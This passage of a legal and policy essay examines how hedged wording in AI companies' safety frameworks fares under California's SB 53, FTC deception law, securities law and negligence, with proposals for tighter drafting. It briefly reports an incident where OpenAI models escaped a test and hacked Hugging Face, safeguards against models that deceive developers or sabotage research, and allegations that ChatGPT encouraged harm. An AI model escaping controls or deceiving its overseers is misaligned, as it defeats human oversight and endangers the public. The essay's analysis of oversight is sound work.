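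*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that companies already hedged before SB 53 took effect, so the law can't be the only cause. The law also makes it harder for companies to weaken their commitments in some ways. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so it would have to hedge in public. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

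But the 30-day period leaves a gap. A company could drop a safeguard on March 1, release a model without it on March 10 and publish the new framework on March 31. Anyone who checked the model on its release date would compare it with the old framework. The law isn't clear on whether the company had to follow the old framework until it published the new one.

There is a serious argument for letting companies write the text. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early but may leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws by making companies disclose what they do and giving the state ways to verify it. That justifies some freedom over methods, but it is a weaker defence of wording so loose that the state has nothing to verify.

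### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to serve as its framework under the law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It said the scaling policy would remain voluntary and reflect its view of best practice, even where that went beyond legal requirements.

Gallagher works at the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' promises. She calls the compliance framework significantly thinner and writes that it defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. So the law mostly doesn't cover Anthropic's more detailed promises. For example, if Anthropic finished a risk report three days later than its scaling policy requires, that alone wouldn't breach its compliance framework.

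Though narrower in other ways, the compliance framework covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological threats, all of which GovAI found had been removed from version 3.0 of the scaling policy. The ban on misleading statements also covers what a company says about its management of catastrophic risk in general, so Anthropic might break the law by falsely claiming to have followed its voluntary policy, even though departing from that policy would not be illegal.

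Anthropic has a reasonable motive for keeping the documents apart. A company that can be fined for missing ambitious goals may stop publishing them, and the scaling policy includes some that Anthropic openly doubted it could meet. But Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies couldn't quietly abandon their commitments. The law does that only for commitments in the compliance framework, and Anthropic chose which ones to put there.

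### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for the release, says the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. But the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests, so the company couldn't rule it out.

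The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The group argued that a High rating required extra safeguards against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages its research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place. OpenAI replied that its framework was "ambiguous" and that the group had misread it.

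| Reading | When the framework requires the safeguards | Did GPT-5.3-Codex need them? |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project's | When a model is High for cybersecurity. | Yes. |
| OpenAI's | When a model is High for cybersecurity and can also work independently for long periods. | Only if it had that autonomy. |

If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI has little defence, because it concedes in its report that its monitoring of models used inside the company would be inadequate for the formal safeguards report that such risks require.

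OpenAI's reading makes the case depend on the model's autonomy, which the company admitted it had no robust way to measure. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its internal experts, and concluded that the model had not shown the required autonomy. Yet the same report describes US government testers watching the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks for tens of hours. That doesn't prove the model met OpenAI's definition, but it weakens the conclusion. OpenAI also assumed that the model had the dangerous cyber capability because it couldn't rule this out, but didn't assume that it had the autonomy, which the company couldn't measure well either.

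Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI acknowledged that readers could think the safeguards were required regardless of autonomy. It said it had "recently realized" this, but explained its intended meaning in the release report instead of amending the framework first. The critics have the better argument about what a reader would have understood. It is harder to predict whether a court would fine a company on that basis, since judges may hesitate to penalise it for following one reasonable reading of an unclear text. But if they resolved every ambiguity in the company's favour, they would reward bad drafting.

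The law's good-faith exception covers statements, so it might excuse OpenAI for honestly but mistakenly claiming that it had complied. It doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework.

Neither the attorney general nor a court has publicly ruled on the complaint. In February the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. It has since opened a formal investigation of OpenAI over a different incident, in which the company's models escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The office served a subpoena on the company on September 29, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena can compel OpenAI to hand over records, a power that critics of a voluntary pledge don't have.

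### A second complaint, under a new framework

In May 2026, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework replaced the Preparedness Framework, whose wording had caused the dispute, as the company's official framework for SB 53. This separated OpenAI's legal commitments from its main safety policy, as Anthropic had already done.

The new document describes risk tiers for models, but OpenAI published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had breached SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied.

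OpenAI can partly defend the missing label because it promised to use the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". The omission matters little for cyberattacks, because OpenAI published a rating under the Preparedness Framework, whose definition of High is almost identical to the new framework's Tier 2. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down.

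The hedge helps less there, because a company can qualify its own promises but not its duties under the statute. OpenAI also wrote, without a qualifier, that models "undergo" evaluations before deployment to indicate whether they have reached a new tier. If it assessed GPT-6 Astra for loss of control, SB 53 required it to publish a summary by the release date. If it made no assessment, it would have to explain how that was consistent with its framework.

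The same document also has different effects in different places. In California, OpenAI's statement that it "may solicit" outside advice largely determines what it has to do. In Europe, OpenAI has signed a code that requires outside evaluation of most new models, and it still has that duty despite the softer wording in its own document.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face incident. This gap came from the law's definition of a critical safety incident, not from company hedges. The definition mostly requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, so an escape that hurts nobody will usually fall outside it. Three weeks before the complaint about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen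 SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### "Reasonable care" in the law California rejected

California's legislature had passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. An earlier draft would have required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, but lawmakers softened this to "reasonable care", a standard courts already apply to drivers, doctors and manufacturers.

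SB 1047 would have required more of developers than SB 53 does, even though its main duty was hedged and SB 53's is not. Under SB 1047, a court could have found a developer careless even if it had followed its own policy perfectly, whereas a developer with a careless policy complies with SB 53 by following it. SB 53 mentions "due care" only in its opening findings, where the legislature observes that collective safety will partly depend on it, and developers can't be fined for failing to meet those findings.

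In his message vetoing SB 1047, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Governor Gavin Newsom agreed that California needed safety protocols and enforceable consequences, but objected that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. Developers could also fairly have complained that nobody knew what reasonable care in training a frontier model involved, and that courts would have had to decide case by case, perhaps after an accident. Under SB 53, a company at least knows which text it has to follow.

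### New York and Japan

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, but it requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The version legislators first passed, in June 2025, would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They dropped that ban in a deal with the governor, so New York, like California, gave up an outward-facing standard and kept the duty to publish a framework and follow it. Illinois has also enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

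Japan's AI law of 2025 relies on *doryoku gimu*, or duties to make an effort, which are common in Japanese legislation and usually carry no penalty. Businesses that use AI must try to use it to become more efficient and create new industries, so this duty is mainly about adopting AI, not making it safe. They must also cooperate with government policy. The law words that duty more firmly, but neither duty carries a fine. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and can give companies guidance.

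Such duties can still matter, because Japan has sometimes used them as a first step. Under its 1985 law on equal employment, employers only had to try to treat women equally in hiring and promotion. A 1997 amendment turned that duty into a ban on discrimination. AI law may not follow the same path, but a duty to make an effort gives the government a basis for guidance before it is ready to punish anyone.

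### Has federal action displaced the state laws?

The Trump administration wants a single national AI policy. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. On March 20, 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override such laws but, as Gallagher noted, proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the override as a goal the federal government had not achieved.

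An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and Congress had not passed a replacement. In November 2026 Ziosi and her colleagues were still advising California on how to implement SB 53. If Congress did override the state laws without adding federal duties, the companies' compliance frameworks would lose their legal force in the United States. OpenAI could then decide for itself whether a risk tier was "appropriate and practicable", and no attorney general could challenge its decision.

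## Can a company be held to a hedged promise it made to the public?

If Congress overrode the state AI laws, older laws would still cover much of what AI companies tell the public. A regulator could treat a broken safety promise as deceptive marketing, shareholders could treat it as securities fraud, and an injured person could use it as evidence of negligence. Each of them has to prove more than that the company broke its promise. The regulator, for example, has to prove that the promise was likely to mislead customers, and the injured person that the company was careless. A hedge can therefore protect a company well under one law and hardly at all under another.

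### How the FTC decides whether a promise is deceptive

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in most industries. Under its *Policy Statement on Deception* (FTC, 1983), a letter to Congress, a company deceives consumers if it says or omits something material that is likely to mislead people who are acting reasonably. Something is material if it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone was misled. It presumes that express claims are material, and generally treats safety claims as material too.

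Ambiguous wording can hurt a company under this test. If reasonable consumers could understand a statement in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. OpenAI defended itself in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex by calling its framework ambiguous. In a deception case, that admission could help the FTC if the critics' reading was reasonable.

A hedge also has to be where people will see it. Accurate text may not correct a misleading headline, because readers may look no further, and fine print may not be enough either. The FTC (2016) wrote that companies must disclose such qualifications "prominently and unambiguously". Anthropic's 2025 policy put its exception about competitors in a footnote, so the FTC could have argued that readers understood the promise as unconditional.

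Phrasing a claim as an opinion gives limited protection. "We believe our safeguards are adequate" is still deceptive if the company doesn't believe it, or if readers would reasonably take it as a statement of fact. The FTC generally ignores puffery (exaggeration that ordinary people don't take seriously), but it rejected a puffery defence for a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle".

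Suppose a company has never had outsiders test any of its models. The FTC's test would probably treat these hypothetical statements differently.

| Public statement | Probable result |
|---|---|
| "Outside experts test every model before release." | Deceptive, because it is an express and false claim about safety. |
| "Outside experts test our models as appropriate." | Deceptive if readers would reasonably infer that outside tests sometimes happen. |
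| "We may ask outside experts to test our models." | Hard to challenge, unless the company had already decided never to ask. |
| "We care deeply about safety." | Puffery, unless the context makes it sound like a specific claim. |

The FTC would find it harder to connect a safety framework to consumers' choices. A school choosing a chatbot probably cares whether it is safe for pupils, but may not care how the developer defines its threshold for automated AI research, even though that threshold could matter far more to the world.

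### Two decades of "reasonable" data security

The FTC has often acted against companies that hedged their promises about data security in much the same way. The Atlantic Council's *"Reasonable" cybersecurity in forty-seven cases* reviewed 47 cases that the agency brought between 2002 and 2024. The FTC's complaint used the word "reasonable" in 44 of them. The other three concerned false claims about a specific practice, such as end-to-end encryption.

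The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even when a company has promised nothing. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A company whose privacy policy is too hedged to promise anything could therefore defeat a deception claim and still lose on unfairness.

The FTC typically argues that a company's security was unreasonable by citing public warnings, cheap fixes the company ignored, and earlier FTC cases. It told one company that experts had warned about weak passwords since the late 1990s, and another that free software to protect stored credentials had been available since 2008. It could use similar evidence against an AI developer that left a widely reported jailbreak unfixed when a free filter would have blocked it.

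Becker (2020) notes in *When Congress Makes No Policy Choice* that companies settled all but one of the FTC's data security cases. The FTC's idea of "reasonable" therefore comes mostly from its own complaints and settlements, but two appeals courts have examined how vague the standard can be.

#### Wyndham: specific enough for a law

The hotel company Wyndham told customers that it made "commercially reasonable efforts" to maintain firewalls and other safeguards, and warned that "guaranteed security" doesn't exist. According to the FTC, hackers broke in three times in 2008 and 2009, took payment card details from more than 619,000 consumers, and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud losses. The FTC also alleged that one hotel's system used "micros" as both its user name and its password.

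The FTC claimed that Wyndham's security was unfair and its privacy policy deceptive. A trial judge refused to dismiss either claim, so neither the hedge nor the warning ended the case early. Wyndham appealed on unfairness, arguing that the FTC had never specified which security measures the law required. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit rejected that argument because the statute requires companies to weigh the likely harm to consumers against the cost of better security.

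Suppose, using invented odds, that better security would cost $500,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $10.6 million fraud from 30% to 10%. The expected benefit would be 0.2 × $10.6 million, or $2.12 million a year, so refusing to pay for it would be hard to defend. If the chance fell only from 3% to 1%, the expected benefit would be $212,000 a year, and the company could reasonably refuse.

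The judges accepted that some cases would be close, but thought Wyndham's was not. The FTC had alleged that the company used no firewall at all at critical points. And after being hacked twice, the company should have known that a court might find against it. The judges held that the FTC can treat poor cybersecurity as an unfair practice and that Wyndham had fair notice of what the statute meant, but they didn't decide whether the company had broken the law.

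#### LabMD: too vague for an order

LabMD, a medical laboratory, had a policy against unauthorised software, but someone installed a file-sharing program on its billing manager's computer. The program exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. The FTC found LabMD's security unreasonable and ordered it to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme.

In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was unfair, but struck down the FTC's order requiring a reasonable security programme. If the FTC later accused LabMD of omitting a safeguard, one expert might testify that a reasonable programme needed it and an equally qualified expert might disagree. Nothing in the order would help a judge choose between them. At the time, a violation could bring a penalty of up to $41,484 a day, or about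 $15 million a year. The judges thought it unfair to threaten a company with penalties of that size without telling it what to do.

The two rulings are compatible. "Reasonable" was specific enough for a statute that requires every business to weigh costs against harm, but not for an order that exposes one business to daily fines. The judges in the LabMD case added that the FTC could probably have enforced a narrow order to stop the company's employees from installing unauthorised programs.

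The FTC then made its orders more specific. Of the 14 later orders the Atlantic Council studied, 12 required penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system, and 6 required multifactor authentication. The orders also kept a general duty to identify and control risks, since a fixed list of safeguards would become outdated over the 20 years an order usually lasts.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the ban on unfair and deceptive practices, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the agency to recover money for consumers. The main penalty may therefore be the order the agency issues against the company. If an AI company misled customers about outside testing, the FTC could order it to commission specified tests, and the company would risk a fine each time it skipped one.

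### The 2026 inquiry and the states' lawsuits

The day after President Trump announced the AI companies' "morally binding" accord, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that the agency sent them formal demands for documents on October 14. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026).

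By comparing marketing materials with internal records, FTC investigators could check whether a company did what it told customers. Outsiders usually can't check this when the promise is hedged. A demand for documents is not an accusation, however, and the FTC may never bring a case.

On the same day, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that they accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. They allege that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage some users to harm themselves or others. The states still have to prove these allegations. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" age-based protections and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States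 Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

A company can fairly warn that its protections won't be perfect, as both Wyndham and OpenAI did. But the FTC accused Wyndham of deception for lacking protections it had described, not for failing to stop every hacker. OpenAI's caveat would likewise be a weak defense if the states proved that the company had described protections it didn't have or concealed risks it knew about.

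The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that they are aligned with human values. That restriction would be much stricter than most company frameworks, but it could have the same problem as the order in LabMD, because experts disagree about what would demonstrate alignment. The LabMD ruling doesn't bind state courts, but a state judge might have the same concern.

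State lawsuits can also cost companies far more than a first FTC case. Levy (2026) noted in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. The settlement gives other companies a reason to take such claims seriously, though it isn't a court finding.

### Why investors can rarely sue over aspirations

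Shareholders who sue for securities fraud must show that the company misled them about something that mattered to their investment. US courts usually dismiss the case if the company only expressed an aspiration. A statement such as "we strive for the highest ethical standards" is almost impossible to prove false, and a reasonable investor wouldn't buy shares because of it.

In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), shareholders sued over the company's code of ethics. The chief executive, Mark Hurd, had promoted the code but resigned in 2010 after an internal investigation found that he had violated it. The Ninth Circuit held that the code described how the company wanted people to behave and didn't imply that everyone always complied. Securities rules effectively require listed companies to have such a code, so a contrary ruling could have turned every violation into a possible fraud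 claim.

The statements in *Singh v. Cigna* (2019) sounded more factual. The health insurer Cigna had told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with Medicare rules and expected to keep devoting significant resources to compliance. The government later suspended it from enrolling new Medicare customers because of serious compliance failures. The Second Circuit found the statements too generic for investors to rely on. The court also counted the surrounding hedges in the company's favor, noting that Cigna's description of the rules as numerous and complex suggested caution about how well it was complying.

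A company loses this protection when it gives details that investors can compare with the facts. In 2014 the same court revived a lawsuit against JinkoSolar, a solar manufacturer that had told investors about its pollution-control equipment and its environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day. The investors accused the company of not disclosing that these measures were failing to prevent serious pollution. "We are committed to safety" is similarly weak evidence against an AI company, but a false statement that "independent laboratories tested all our models last year" would be strong evidence.

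Adding "we believe" to a statement doesn't always protect a company from liability. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about the basis for it. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never consulted a lawyer. An AI company that told investors it believed its model was safe, without mentioning that it had skipped its main safety tests, could mislead them in the same way.

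These rules will matter more as AI companies sell shares to the public. Anthropic has filed a prospectus, and the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* described OpenAI in 2026 as openly preparing for a listing. Investors who sue over a false statement in an offering's registration documents don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The statutory protection for forecasts with adequate warnings also doesn't apply to initial public offerings.

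Securities law protects investors' money rather than the public's safety. If a company breaks a safety promise and its share price rises because it released a model sooner, its shareholders have no loss to sue over. They might sue only after an accident or a scandal lowered the price.

### When a promise becomes evidence of negligence

Someone injured by an AI system could sue the company for negligence. They would generally have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the injury. Florida included a negligence claim when it sued OpenAI in June (PPC Land, 2026). The state wants the court to rule that OpenAI breached its duty of care to Florida consumers, according to the privacy group EPIC.

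A judge or jury decides what was reasonable, so a company can't lower the standard by writing "as appropriate" in its own policy. If it skipped a test because it considered the test inappropriate, it would have to defend that judgement, and it couldn't do so just by showing that its competitors skipped the test too. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, which would have given warning of the storm, even though few tug companies supplied them.

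A firm promise can help an injured person prove that the company knew about a risk and had a practical way to reduce it. But a company that breaks its own policy is not automatically negligent. In *Wal-Mart v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle in a shop's garden area, and the trial judge told jurors that Wal-Mart's rules tended to show what it regarded as ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because a company may ask more of its staff than the law requires, and courts shouldn't discourage that. Under this approach, an AI company could publish a demanding framework without making every missed goal proof of negligence. It would have less reason to hedge than under California's SB 53, which penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks.

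A company can also create a duty by volunteering to protect people. In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground after a Coast Guard lighthouse went dark. The Coast Guard didn't have to operate the lighthouse, but the Supreme Court held that once it did and sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out. Many US courts apply a similar rule to private companies. The injured person usually has to show that the company's carelessness increased the danger, or that someone relied on its help.

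Hedges matter more under this rule because they limit what the company undertook to do. If the police had relied on the promise of immediate notification in xAI's draft framework and reduced their own monitoring, a victim could argue that xAI had taken on a duty to warn the police. It would be hard to argue that anyone reasonably relied on the "may" in the final version.

Even if the promise were firm, most victims would struggle to prove they relied on it, since few people read safety frameworks. Courts also disagree about whether a promise creates a duty if the company never starts to carry it out. A company that monitored its users carelessly would be easier to sue than one that had only announced a plan to monitor them.

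### Musk v. OpenAI

OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation hedged its promise to share technology in two ways. It said that the nonprofit would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". "Seek to" requires only an effort, and "when applicable" leaves open who decides when sharing is right.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it, sued in 2024, claiming it had abandoned its nonprofit mission. The claims that went to trial were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the case was about much more than open-source software. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and OpenAI's for-profit structure unwound.

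After a three-week trial in May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The jurors stopped at the first question on their form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The wording of the founding promise therefore didn't decide the case, and neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had broken it.

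If they had reached that question, OpenAI could have relied on "when applicable" to argue that releasing a powerful model to everyone was dangerous and so not for the public benefit. Musk could have replied that the phrase allowed exceptions but not a business built mainly on closed models. His argument seems stronger against OpenAI's overall direction than against its handling of any particular model.

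A hedged promise can also make it harder to sue in time. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 without publishing the model, but one closed model didn't prove that the company had given up on open source. Suppose the law gives people three years to sue from when they should have realised a promise had been broken. Someone who sues over the first closed model may have too little evidence of a breach, but may miss the deadline by waiting for a clear pattern. If OpenAI had promised to publish every model within a year of release, it would have been clear when the three years began.

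## How can a commitment stay flexible and still be checked?

A firm deadline for publishing every model would have made OpenAI's founding promise easy to check, but it would also have required OpenAI to publish any model it considered dangerous. A drafter can make a commitment both flexible and checkable by letting the company decide and requiring it to record what it decided and why.

### Seven drafting devices

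Suppose a company promises to test its models during training "as appropriate". The table shows seven ways to tighten that promise while leaving the company some judgement, and which of the five questions each one mainly answers.

| Device | Example wording | Question it answers | Cost | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed factors | "We will weigh the model's latest scores, its growth since the last test and who can use it." | Against what benchmark? | The list may omit a new danger. | Give an awkward factor almost no weight. |
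| Outside benchmark | "We will test as often as the named industry standard requires." | Against what benchmark? | The standard may be out of date. | Lobby for a weak standard. |
| Minimum | "We will test at least every three months." | Against what benchmark? | Some tests will be pointless. | Run quick, weak tests. |
| Written reasons | "If we skip a planned test, we will publish the reason within 14 days." | On what record? | Staff time, and some risk of revealing secrets. | Use a stock phrase. |
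| Burden of proof | "Skipping a test is a breach unless we prove that it was unnecessary." | Who can challenge the decision? | A company that decided well but kept poor records would lose. | Accept its own proof. |
| Independent decision or review | "An outside evaluator must approve any decision to skip a test." | Who decides? | Delay, and another organisation with access to secrets. | Hire a friendly evaluator. |
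| Change log | "We will publish every change to this policy, with reasons, before it takes effect." | On what record? | Slower corrections. | Move the details into an internal document. |

Most of these devices are weak alone. A company can claim to have weighed every factor on a list, and nobody can contradict it unless it also has to write down how it weighed them. Reversing the burden of proof works against British employers because they have to convince a criminal court. Under a voluntary policy with no outside judge, the company itself would decide whether it had met that burden.

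A minimum has to be measured in the right unit. A company that tests every three months could train a model with ten times the computing power in two months and finish it between tests. A commitment to test "every three months, or whenever computing power doubles, whichever comes first" would prevent this and still let the company test more often.

A change log helps outsiders tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found difficult without one. But a log doesn't prevent a company from weakening its commitment. A company that wanted to bind itself more tightly could also promise that any looser version won't apply to models already in training, so it couldn't raise a threshold just as a model was about to cross it.

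None of the seven devices specifies what happens after a breach. A company can add a modest consequence to its own commitment, such as delaying a release until it has run the missing test. A fine or damages would require a statute or a contract.

Wang and colleagues had to invent tests for many of the White House commitments, and they recommend that each commitment specify what evidence would show that a company had fulfilled it. They also suggest a public progress report, for example six months after signing. Drafters would benefit just as much from asking what evidence would show a breach.

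### Three clauses rewritten

The Seoul signatories promised public transparency "except insofar as" it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, and readers can't tell when a company has used that exception. A company could promise this instead:

> We will publish our risk assessment by the day we release a model. We may withhold a passage only if the harm from publishing it would outweigh the public benefit. We will mark each gap and give the reason. We will show the full text to the government's AI testing institute, which may publish any disagreement.

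Anyone could now spot a late assessment or a gap with no stated reason. The institute could detect an unmarked gap by comparing the two texts. The rewrite also makes clear that the same weighing applies to safety risks and commercial secrets. Its main weakness is that a company could leave an embarrassing result out of both versions, so the commitment would also need to list what every assessment must contain.

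Under Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, a safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary" after release, and the current version keeps "may". A stricter clause could still let the company decide whether an update was needed:

> We will review each safety case every six months, and within 14 days of learning that someone has bypassed a safeguard it relies on. A named officer will update the safety case or record why it is still sound. We will publish the date and outcome of each review.

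If a researcher told the company about a bypass on March 1 and the company had published no review by the end of the month, that would be good evidence of a breach, even if the safety case turned out to need no changes. The officer could still approve every safety case after a glance. Someone outside the team would have to read the officer's records to catch that.

The third clause is the promise in some safety frameworks that a company "may consider" a pause. The company may also not consider it, so read literally, no evidence could ever show a breach. This version makes stopping the default:

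> If a model reaches our threshold, or our tests cannot rule this out, we will stop training and deploying it until the safeguards in Annex B are in place. The board's safety committee may lift the stop earlier only if management proves in writing that the remaining risk is within the limit in Annex C. The committee will publish its decision and reasons within seven days.

The company would breach the clause if, after the tests, it released the model or trained it further before either the safeguards were in place or a committee had made a decision. Outsiders could see a release but would need an auditor or a whistleblower to learn about further training. The company would sometimes stop for a false alarm, which could be expensive. It could also choose tests that its models were unlikely to fail, so how well the clause works depends on the quality of the tests and the two annexes.

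This clause doesn't solve the problem of competitors who carry on. A company could let the committee consider them, but the committee would then have to publish that reason under its own name.

### Do written reasons improve conduct?

Companies listed in the UK have long had to give reasons of this kind, under a system known as "comply or explain". The UK Corporate Governance Code includes detailed provisions, such as a nine-year limit on how long someone should chair a board. A company may depart from a provision, but the stock market's listing rules require it to disclose and explain the departure (Flockhart, 2026, *Corporate Reporting*).

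The early evidence was mixed. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate governance in the UK*, studied 245 non-financial companies between 1998 and 2004. Compliance rose, but companies that didn't comply often gave standard explanations, and the researchers found problems with monitoring and enforcement. The duty to explain may not have caused the rise, since investors could have pushed companies to comply without it.

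The explanations are poor partly because the rules require a company to give reasons but don't regulate their content. Shrives and Brennan (2015), in *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance*, had to devise seven quality characteristics to judge what large UK companies wrote.

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which publishes the code, checks a sample of annual reports each year. The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) shows that the number of companies disclosing at least one departure fell from 73 in the 2022 review to 63, 28 and then 25 in the next three reviews. Improved conduct is only one possible explanation for the fall. A provision on executives' pensions used to account for many departures, but only three companies reported departing from it in 2025.

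Several companies also reported full compliance despite a clear departure they hadn't disclosed, according to the FRC's *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026). Others may have followed a provision that didn't suit them. When it announced that guidance, the FRC (2026) acknowledged that investors, advisers and companies had come to view departures with suspicion, so companies declared full compliance even where another arrangement would have served shareholders better. If critics treated every exception an AI company published as a scandal, the company might also stop reporting exceptions, or write a policy so loose that it never needed one.

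The number of companies disclosing a departure rose to 39 out of 100, according to the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026). This was the first review under a revised code, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The FRC didn't treat the rise as a failure, but it called the quality of explanations inconsistent. A year earlier, the FRC (2025) had said that companies were increasingly giving clear and meaningful explanations.

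The guidance includes examples of weak explanations. One company kept a chair who hadn't been independent when appointed, and justified this by writing that its directors had found that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively". That is about as informative as an AI company saying it didn't consider a test appropriate. The FRC wants a company to name the provision it hasn't followed, give a convincing reason, describe the risks and what it is doing about them, and indicate when it expects to comply. An AI company that skipped an outside test could similarly name the test, explain why it skipped it, describe its other precautions and give a date for running it.

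Even a good explanation may not change what a company does. The code recommends that an outsider help review the board's performance at least every three years. The FRC's model of a fuller explanation comes from a company whose outside review was due in 2021. Each year the company decided that too many directors had changed for an outside review to be of much use, and it ran an internal one instead. Readers learn what happened, including that the company was still putting off the outside review years later.

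Shareholders who don't accept an explanation can vote against the directors. Inchley reports in *The FRC's Annual Review of UK Corporate Governance Reporting* that ISS, which advises investors on voting, often bases its recommendations on how convincing a company's explanation is. Most people who read an AI company's safety framework have no vote. The British experience suggests that requiring explanations makes departures easier to see, but there is much less evidence that it improves conduct. The requirement would probably achieve less in AI unless a board committee, regulator or auditor could reject a bad explanation.

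### Could outside auditors check compliance?

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an independent reviewer check whether a company follows its own framework. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews when the paper was written. The paper separates compliance from adequacy, which is whether following the framework would keep risks acceptable, so a company with a weak framework could easily pass a compliance review.

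*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes grading the frameworks themselves on seven criteria, each from A to F. Auditors with access to confidential information could apply the rubric, but many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, so two auditors might give different grades. It is easier to check whether a company complies with its framework, provided the framework is specific enough.

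Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing optional clauses with conditional ones, which state when the company will act. For example, Anthropic's 2025 policy said that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, and it could instead have specified when it would consult experts. Flexible commitments often can't be checked as written, and hiring an auditor doesn't remove the need to redraft them. Homewood and colleagues warn that a reviewer may be unable to determine whether a company kept a vague commitment, and that the review could become a box-ticking exercise.

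Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) go further in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposing that auditors check a company's claims and also judge its practices against regulations and industry best practice. The auditors would choose their own criteria instead of accepting the company's, which would help with the White House accord's test of whether controls are "operating as intended".

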